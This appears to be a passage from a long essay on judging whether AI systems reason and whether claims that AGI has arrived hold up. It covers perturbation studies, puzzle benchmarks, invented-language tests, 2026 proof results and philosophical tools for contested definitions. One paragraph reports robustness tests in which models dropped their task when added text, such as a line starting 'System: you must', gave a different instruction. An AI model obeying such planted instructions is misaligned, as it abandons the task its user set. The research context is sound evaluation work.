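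Published contracts may have been in the system's training data. Someone other than the company should have checked the answer key, ideally by looking at cases where the system and the key disagree. If the system and the people both score near 100 per cent, that shows only that the contracts were too easy to show which was better. The tested task may also be a small part of the job. A system could find every faulty clause and still be unable to tell a client which ones are worth arguing about.

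## Deciding whether a result shows reasoning

A system that matches people on a fair test may or may not have reasoned its way to the answers. People who argue about this mostly accept the same scores but disagree about what reasoning requires. Most of their positions fall under three standards.

### Three standards

Under the results standard, whether a system shows reasoning depends only on whether it correctly answers problems that are new to it. Turing's game applied this standard, since a machine could win regardless of how it worked internally. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, applies a similar standard to language models, and counts writing a correct program for solving a puzzle as "intact reasoning capabilities", even if the model fails when it has to write out every move. Wrong answers count against a system under this standard, and so does evidence that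 it had seen the problems before.

The robustness standard also requires the process to be general. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent uses logical steps to reach a novel goal, a definition meant to exclude both memory and the imitation of familiar steps. They can't observe the process directly, so they change a problem in ways that shouldn't matter and check whether the answers stay correct. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, also requires a system to refuse or flag a question that has no answer. Under the robustness standard, a sharp fall in accuracy after a harmless change counts against a system, even if its original score was perfect.

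The mechanism standard requires the right kind of process inside the system. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) applies this standard to the steps that models write out before they answer, and dismisses them as "surface-level simulations rather than cognitive processes". On this view, a model asked why the sky is blue predicts "Rayleigh scattering" at once and then makes up an explanation, so removing the explanation would barely affect accuracy. That may be true of facts the model already knows, but it is false in general. Cobbe and colleagues' model lost three quarters of its accuracy on school problems when it had to answer without writing out the steps.

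A stricter version of the mechanism standard excludes such behaviour and requires evidence from inside the model, much as the causal account of validity does. Freiesleben doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Neither side can produce decisive evidence until someone specifies which internal process would count as reasoning.

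Researchers also switch between standards. The *GSM-Symbolic* experiments test robustness, but the paper appeals to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese gives perfect Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Searle's point is about the mechanism behind the replies, and no experiment on changed word problems could establish it, because the person in the room would pass every one.

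### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 problems that need the same steps as the originals, and tested 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem with such a clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

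| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than their average on the changed ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models of the time couldn't do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate steps from their training data. But changing names and numbers lowered GPT-4o's score by only a tenth of a point, while adding an irrelevant clause lowered it by almost 32 points, so the two results need separate explanations.

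The smaller drops have not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, point out that 50 versions of one problem are not independent, because a model that struggles with one version will probably struggle with the rest. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty, and only eight showed a significant change. For five of those eight, the effect disappeared under all four alternative prompt formats. The changed problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and this difference accounted for half of the remaining cases.

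Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under an earlier critic's assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point. That is hard to accept for drops of a few points, which could be due to chance. But 100 original problems are too few to rule out a small real drop.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, and chance can't plausibly explain a fall of 32 points. It is less clear what the fall means, because school problems rarely mention anything useless, so a solver could take the small kiwis as a hint that they don't count. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, which strongly suggests the subtraction that the models made. Other errors are harder to excuse. When a problem gave today's prices and said that everything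 was 10 per cent cheaper last year, o1-preview answered with last year's total of $261.90 instead of today's $291.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a way to find out why irrelevant clauses make a model less accurate on word problems. The method compares each irrelevant clause with a second clause of the same length that contains the same number but has no bearing on any calculation, such as a descriptive detail. If the second clause doesn't reduce accuracy, the model must be misreading what the first one means. If it reduces accuracy just as much, an extra number is enough to cause the errors.

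Golsefid expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models from 2024 and 2025. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and changes of layout. GPT-4o mini failed when irrelevant or unnecessary material surrounded the problem, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not, so this weakness isn't common to all language models. All four models failed at the original task when the added text contained a different instruction. When a problem had an impossible premise, all four usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

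Failure on impossible premises is better evidence of poor reasoning than obedience to a line such as "System: you must" followed by a wrong instruction. A model that obeys such a line may be reasoning well about the wrong task, but nobody told the models to accept an impossible premise.

### Puzzles of rising difficulty

In June 2025, an Apple team that included several of the same researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing their logic (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). Developers train these models to write out intermediate steps at length before they answer. One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at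 least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to about zero, at around seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they were well short of their length limit. Even giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

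Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied within days. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero. Lawsen also argued that models were running out of space or cutting their answers short to save it. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for the full solution for 12 disks but not for 13. When asked instead to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, several models did so with very high accuracy in a small number of trials.

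The objection about River Crossing is correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Accuracy still collapses, starting at puzzle sizes whose solutions fit easily within the output limit. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stop before reaching that limit. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves, and these models typically made an illegal move about 40 moves into the eight-disk puzzle.

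Small slips are a more promising explanation. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is that probability multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% reliable per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |
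| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

The 99 per cent column looks a lot like a collapse, even though it assumes that each move is as reliable in a large puzzle as in a small one. But constant reliability doesn't quite fit the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time, which takes a reliability of about 99.9 per cent per move. At that rate it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about three times in four, but it almost never did, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

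Two later studies tested models without requiring a long answer. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give only a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques et al., 2025), a model made one move at a time and was shown the resulting position. This neither prevented nor delayed the collapse. Output limits therefore can't be the main reason for the failures.

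River Crossing gave the opposite result. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, where the models in the Apple study had already failed. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, a much shorter puzzle with very few valid solutions. On this puzzle, the reported collapse reflected the particular models and the faulty set-up more than a general limit.

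The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that models from 2025 could state the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't reliably work through the moves themselves. This failure counts against them under the robustness standard. Their success at writing the program is weak evidence of reasoning even under the results standard, because the solution is famous and probably appeared in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues note.

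### Invented languages

Sceptics often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. The strong form of this claim is that models only reproduce surface regularities, such as which words tend to appear near each other. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) tested the strong form with invented languages. The researchers described each language's rules in plain English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct results look nothing like ordinary text. Relying on familiar word patterns would therefore lead a model away from the right answer.

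GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model trained only to continue text, and Qwen with its thinking mode on and off each did every task 50 times. In one group of tasks, the models wrote an ordinary English story, then an English story after seeing a list of rare letter pairs, and then a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models merely echoed their prompts, the list would have had a similar effect on the second and third stories. The median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's stories was 0 per cent in the first, 0.2 per cent in the second and 57 per cent in the third.

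Another group of tasks required systems to put a second, irrelevant verb beside every verb. When the instructions added that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every system produced pairs that were further apart in meaning. The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules, in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. Qwen with thinking occasionally matched the answer key exactly on the translation tasks.

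Memorization is unlikely to explain the models' successes. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The strong parrot claim is that models never get beyond surface patterns, so a few clear cases of rule-following are enough to refute it, despite the many failures.

The study doesn't show that models reason, and its authors say so. It also doesn't refute the position in *GSM-Symbolic*, because Mirzadeh and colleagues thought models could match fairly abstract reasoning steps, not only surface patterns, but that this still fell short of formal reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that almost anything counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be arbitrarily abstract. Calling a model's work "just pattern matching" is therefore uninformative unless the speaker says which patterns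 they mean and what a reasoner would do differently.

### Open problems and unpublished calculations

The systems in those experiments are much weaker than the ones that began solving famous open problems in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version of that proof also passed computer checks, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December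 2026).

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished physics research calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right. The graders initially marked several of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data, since nobody had published solutions to these problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents had to turn a method into a complete proof, and the dispute doesn't concern the physics calculations or the invariant subspace problem.

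Two other sceptical claims also fail. Systems that check their work and try again have now produced long proofs without a faulty step. This counters an argument, cited by Mirzadeh and colleagues, that models are inherently unreliable at complex reasoning because the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The argument holds only if nothing catches the errors along the way. *The Illusion of Thinking* suggested that current approaches were close to a fundamental barrier, and that forecast has also failed. Anyone who uses the results standard should accept that the best systems now reason, at least in mathematics and theoretical physics.

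A proof can't show that a system meets the robustness standard. A proof checker throws away failed attempts, so a system can succeed even if most of its attempts are wrong. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly include a valid proof. The physics result is better evidence of reliability, although with only 50 problems the true success rate could be as low as about 90 per cent. The score also covers only final answers to well-defined questions. Researchers would have to test Astra itself to find out whether it would ignore the small kiwis or object to an impossible premise. Nor can a proof show that a system meets the mechanism standard, because a proof is valid however the system found it.

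Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, raised a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They say solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

This objection does not depend on whether AI systems reason. Even if they reasoned perfectly, mathematicians would learn little from a proof that a computer has checked but nobody can explain, although it would answer the mathematical question. Whether a system understands its own proof is a separate question, which mathematicians could investigate as they would with a student, by asking why the proof needs each of its assumptions or asking the system to adapt it to a related problem.

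### Slips and missing competence

A wrong answer can come from a lack of competence or from an error in performance. Someone who understands multiplication will still get the product of two 20-digit numbers wrong without paper.

One way to test whether a failure comes from weak reasoning or from some other obstacle is to remove the obstacle and see whether the failure goes away. In the Tower of Hanoi, researchers removed the need for a long answer, supplied the algorithm and showed the model the position after each move, and the failures continued. That leaves few other explanations for the failures of the models they tested. Yet similar models could write a correct program for the puzzle, so they knew the procedure but could not carry it out over hundreds of steps. People will disagree about whether such a model "can solve" the puzzle until they say whether they mean knowing the procedure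 or carrying it out.

Recovery from errors is another clue, since someone who notices a mistake and fixes it must have known how to avoid it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on attempts that contained at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step work, the reasoning models recovered and reached the right answer two to three times as often. But they recovered in only 23 per cent of such attempts on one set of visual puzzles, and the ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test. Some of the errors were evidently slips the models could repair, but most were not.

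The distinction is easy to abuse. If a model's defenders can blame every failure on an obstacle, no result will ever count against the model. They should say before the test which obstacles would excuse a failure, and accept the result once those obstacles are removed.

Sceptics have to judge people and machines by the same rule. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who really understood mathematics wouldn't vary as much as the models did when only the names in a problem changed. They didn't give the problems to schoolchildren, some of whom would surely subtract the small kiwis too. If such a pupil corrected the answer after a teacher asked whether size matters, the teacher might call the mistake careless. A model that does the same deserves the same verdict, but one that keeps making the mistake after seeing several worked examples doesn't, and *GSM-Symbolic* reports that some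 models did. Likewise, Astra's one wrong answer in 50 doesn't show that it can't do physics, since nobody concluded that about physicists from the errors in the human solutions.

Successes need the same treatment, since memorised answers aren't evidence that a student or a model can reason. But Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a model's success just because the model used a different method from a person's. We credit other people with reasoning because of what they say and do, even though they usually can't observe their own mental processes. Other people do have brains like ours, so it is safer to assume that they reason in a similar way and will do well on related problems. That is a good reason to test a machine on a wider range of problems before trusting it, but not to judge its individual mistakes more harshly.

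## Judging a claim when definitions conflict

Company executives have begun to announce artificial general intelligence (AGI) without saying which definition they mean. On 3 September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

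OpenAI President Greg Brockman hedged on whether the company had achieved AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. A reporter wanted to know if this was an official declaration of AGI. Brockman replied that nothing in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on the term any more, and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled but said he personally thought "we're there". Huxiu counted three different answers from three OpenAI executives about the company's progress. One said by the end of the year, another said 80 per cent, and Brockman called AGI a spiritual concept.

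Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history: Astra may have begun an era, as the first smartphone did even though it lacked many features of today's phones. This is fair, since Brockman also suggested that people looking back might date AGI to about this model, but it means nobody can check the claim for years. Huang's post, by contrast, was about the present. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied within hours that it offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

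### Astra and the older tests

Researchers have proposed tests of general intelligence since 1950, so one way to judge the claim is to see how Astra does on them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this comparison, and warns at the outset that no test is generally accepted. The evidence on six well-known standards is uneven:

| Proposed standard | What a system must do | Evidence on Astra |
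|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse like a person | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Met in one harness, 62.7% in the other |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Impossible without a robot |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index |
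| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten varied tasks | No success that Marcus knew of in early September |

Astra therefore has one clear pass, which depends on the harness. Its result on freelance work is the closest to a failure, but it covers only remote projects. OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. As EconoTimes noted in October 2026, this leaves open whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition.

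Results from an earlier model are weaker evidence about a newer one than they seem. The newer model will probably converse at least as well, but developers also change how their models talk, and a judge in the imitation game might notice the difference. The AGI Society is stricter about the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI announced a few days after Brockman's remarks. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it, so the discovery can't be credited to Astra, although it shows what OpenAI's systems can do together.

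Many of the other scores can't count for or against AGI. Astra got 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Nobody had said beforehand what score on either test would amount to general intelligence, so admirers and sceptics can both cite the 72.6 per cent in support of their view.

### Whether more evidence would help

People would learn more about Astra by running the missing tests, but that might not end the argument. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, whose proper use people continue to dispute for respectable reasons. Two critics who accept a chemist's finding that a picture was painted in oils can still disagree about whether it is a work of art.

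Gallie set seven conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. Four are about the concept. It must express approval of some achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to weight those parts differently, and the concept must be open to revision as circumstances change. The other three are about the people who use the concept. Each side must know that others dispute its usage and must defend that usage against theirs. All sides must trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to develop what they value in that exemplar.

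"Intelligence" clearly meets the first four conditions. Calling a system intelligent praises it as well as describes it, and the psychological definitions of AGI give the parts of intelligence different weights. The word's use has also changed with circumstances, since people once treated good chess as a mark of intelligence and mostly stopped when computers became good at it. The fifth condition fits September 2026 rather well, when Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" after acknowledging that the term was fuzzy.

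Whether intelligence has a shared exemplar is more doubtful, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves the question open. The obvious candidate is the human mind, since most definitions of AGI compare systems with it. But Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". The evidence for the last condition is stronger. Rival definitions have led to different tests, which have revealed different weaknesses, such as GPT-5's lack of lasting memory and earlier models' poor play in unfamiliar games.

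If a concept meets most of Gallie's conditions, further test results alone probably won't bring agreement on it. Some uses of the concept may still be better than others. Gallie thought that evidence and argument could reasonably strengthen one side's case, even without converting everybody. He also feared that people who realised they could never convert their opponents might stop arguing and try to get their way by force. Marcus accused Huang of a mild version of this when he called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

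### Banning the word

Some disputes that look deep are only about what a word means. In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to identify them. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word. If they don't, it was probably verbal, unless the word stands for something so basic that they have no other way to say it.

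Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports a disagreement over whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that it arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says that today's models don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to train on the whole internet.

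Without the disputed word, Agüera y Arcas is claiming that language models can attempt almost anything a user can describe, and Bach that they need far more text than a person does. Both claims are true, and neither man has reason to deny the other's. To that extent, they disagree only about the word, and they could keep both ideas by calling one breadth and the other learning efficiency.

People who disagree about definitions may also disagree about facts. Agüera y Arcas thinks that mastering language gives these models a much broader capacity, even though people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. If he is right, models with a better command of language should also improve at tasks unlike anything in their training text. Someone who thinks slow learning is a serious handicap would expect them to struggle with those tasks. Researchers can test these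 predictions without deciding what to call the result.

Banning the word "AGI" affects the September statements differently. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, confidently predicted to Information Age that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That prediction doesn't use the word, so the ban doesn't affect it. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does things he could do himself, but faster. To make the claim about a creative spark testable, he would have to say what a system with one would produce. Huang's statement that "AGI has arrived" has no content without the term, so he would have to make a new claim.

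A verbal dispute can still be important. The same two companies could agree on every fact about Astra but argue over the label because investors, customers or regulators respond to it. Chalmers's test distinguishes that dispute from a factual one, but it doesn't determine which side should prevail.

### Replacing the word

Scientists often deal with a vague word by replacing it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, and one of his examples was "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that left them out because it allowed many more generalisations about the animals it covered. Carnap wanted a replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and, where possible, simple. Philosophers now use the term conceptual engineering for the wider practice of assessing concepts and redesigning them for a purpose.

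The purpose of a definition matters a great deal for AGI, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes four purposes. People who only want a common vocabulary can tolerate vagueness. Forecasters need a concept tied to trends they can measure. A safety regulator may want a definition that triggers precautions early, even if it causes some false alarms. Someone who must announce a public verdict can't accept many false alarms, so a definition that serves the regulator well could be useless for the verdict.

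By this method, Huang could have replaced his three words with a more exact claim, for instance that in one harness Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Hardly anyone disputes that claim, but it does badly on similarity because it describes much less than people understand by AGI.

*On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a bad operationalisation of intelligence is worse than none. For example, someone who defines happiness as the number of times a person smiles per day understands happiness less well than before. This is a good argument against careless replacements. Carnap's similarity requirement already rules out counting smiles, since an unhappy waiter can smile all day. But the requirement doesn't specify how much similarity is enough, and people will disagree about how much a replacement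 for "intelligence" can give up in return for exactness.

People who disagree about a definition will also disagree about who gets to choose the purpose it serves. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. A company that chooses the purpose can choose one for which its product already qualifies as AGI. In 2006, astronomers voted through an international body to adopt a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. AI researchers have no equivalent body, and a vote among AI companies would be unlikely to satisfy the companies' critics.

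### Agreeing on the test in advance

People who can't agree on a definition may still agree on a test. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They chose ten very different tasks and treated success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning mathematical proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check.

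In a bet, neither side can change the standard after seeing the result. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing this by helping to write *A Definition of AGI* and then answering Huang with ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support the accusation, because Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks the year before *A Definition of AGI* came out and nearly two years before Astra. But Marcus did choose which of his two standards to cite, and Astra might have done better on the other.

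Forrester is right that the ten tasks set a very high bar. Three of them require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. A system may fail only two tasks, so it has to complete at least one of those three, which almost no person could do. Passing would be impressive evidence of general ability, but failing would not show that a system falls short of an ordinary adult, and Turing's game was one-sided in the same way.

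Even when people agree on a list of tasks, someone has to judge whether an AI has completed them. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread, quotes Marcus as writing after the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. Yet Astra had formalised the Navier–Stokes proof within days of its release, which is close to what the proof task requires. Marcus could answer that the task covers arbitrary proofs and that one success isn't enough. Reasonable judges could disagree about this, and they would find it harder still to agree on what counts as Pulitzer-calibre.

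A public list also gives developers two or three years to prepare for it. Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, described in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, avoids this by letting a judge design any task and keep it secret from both the AI and the human taking the test. But this secrecy prevents anyone from objecting to the task beforehand, so the losing side can complain that the judge chose badly.

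Scientists in other fields who disagree sometimes go further and study the question together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration and used it on his own work. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers as referee, and concluded in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. The older questionnaire had not shown the rise among the others because so many happy people already gave the highest answers, a problem AI researchers call saturation when it affects a benchmark.

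Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed on a set of experiments and on what each theory predicted, and a neutral team then ran the experiments. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory.

Kahneman and Killingsworth had an easier job because both wanted to explain how happy people said they felt. Brundage and Marcus agreed on ten tasks, but many people would reject those tasks as a definition of AGI. Adversarial collaboration would work better on narrower questions of measurement. For example, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation could agree on one harness before the next model comes out, and each could say what score would change its mind about the model.

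### Judging the definitions

A different approach is to judge the definitions before judging the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published by J. E. Aguilera Briones in June 2026, presents a framework for this called DAF-AGI. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether independent people can test if a system meets it, whether it requires breadth, whether it makes clear if the system must act on its own, whether it names a precise comparison group or other standard, and whether it keeps its meaning over time. It deliberately has no total score, since a total would hide differences between the ratings.

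Aguilera Briones rated five definitions, each of a different type. The last column gives each definition's result for the test claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Type of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable | Were those systems AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
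| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels (DeepMind's grid) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Psychological profile (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

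The test claim is persuasive because it combines two standards. It compares AI with the well-educated adult of the psychological definition, which requires matching that adult in every domain, but it counts success on only a selection of tasks. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge the claim in public until its supporters state the tasks, the comparison group and the rule for passing, but does not conclude that it is false.

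Huang's statement is harder to judge than the test claim because it doesn't mention a comparison. Someone who supplied the missing definition would get different answers in September 2026 from those in the table. The verdict on learning efficiency was based on a 2025 contest in which the best entry solved 24 per cent of an earlier set of ARC puzzles, and Astra's results have made that verdict out of date. The psychological verdict was based on GPT-5 and would need a new examination. The economic question is still open, although Astra's results on freelance projects suggest the answer is no.

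Besides its ratings, DAF-AGI includes an audit of the people behind a definition. The audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. In this case, Brockman's company sells Astra, Huang's company sells chips to the AI industry, and neither man named an outside certifier. Under the audit, these facts are reasons to scrutinize a claim, but they don't show that it is false. The audit also counts reputation and intellectual commitment as interests, so it applies to Marcus too, who has a bet on the outcome.

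These questions are useful even to a reader who doubts the ratings, which are much less reliable. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and concedes that nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree or tried the framework on cases chosen by someone else. Aguilera Briones also assembled the task-performance definition, which received all four of the low ratings above, from common phrases, and an actual supporter of that view might have written a better one.

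A second rater applying the framework's own rules could also reach different results. Those rules allow only a "partial" for testability when a definition doesn't settle how to combine scores. Aguilera Briones says the psychological definition leaves this open and cites that as a reason to mark down its stability, but still rates its testability as high. This doesn't affect the verdict on the test claim, but it suggests that other people need to check the ratings before a government or standards body relies on them.

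### Clear from a distance

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is more optimistic about vague terms. He argues that a term can guide people well from far away and become vague only as they approach the thing it describes. Drivers in Edinburgh can follow the signs to London without knowing whether Watford is part of it. That question comes up only when they are nearly there, after the signs have guided them most of the way.

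The history of the term AGI gives this argument some support. A physicist, Mark Gubrud, used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but few people noticed. Huxiu recounts that around 2001 a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with general ability, because people were by then applying "artificial intelligence" to chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The researchers needed a name for a research direction, and the term worked well for that. Legg and Hutter's seventy definitions of intelligence show that people already disagreed about the details in 2007, but the disagreement rarely mattered because a spam filter met almost none of the definitions.

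Older descriptions of the goal have become less clear in the same way. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, among other things. No machine of the time came close. Astra can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes but can't grease a car without a robot, so whether it fits Minsky's description depends on how much weight one gives to greasing a car.

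Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the same confusion. It argues that AI hasn't really crossed the threshold, because people would have stopped arguing if it had. That doesn't follow, because people can keep disagreeing about where a threshold is long after a system has passed some of the proposed ones. Nor does the confusion prove that AGI is here or close, since a badly chosen word can be vague however far away AGI is. Better evidence that it is close is that Astra meets some serious definitions that no system met a few years ago.

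Irving's argument is most reassuring for people who need a direction, such as researchers deciding what to work on, because they can replace AGI with more specific goals as they get closer to it. The argument is less helpful to anyone who has promised to pay money or accept new duties when AGI arrives, because they need to know exactly what counts as AGI.

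## Writing a capability into laws and contracts

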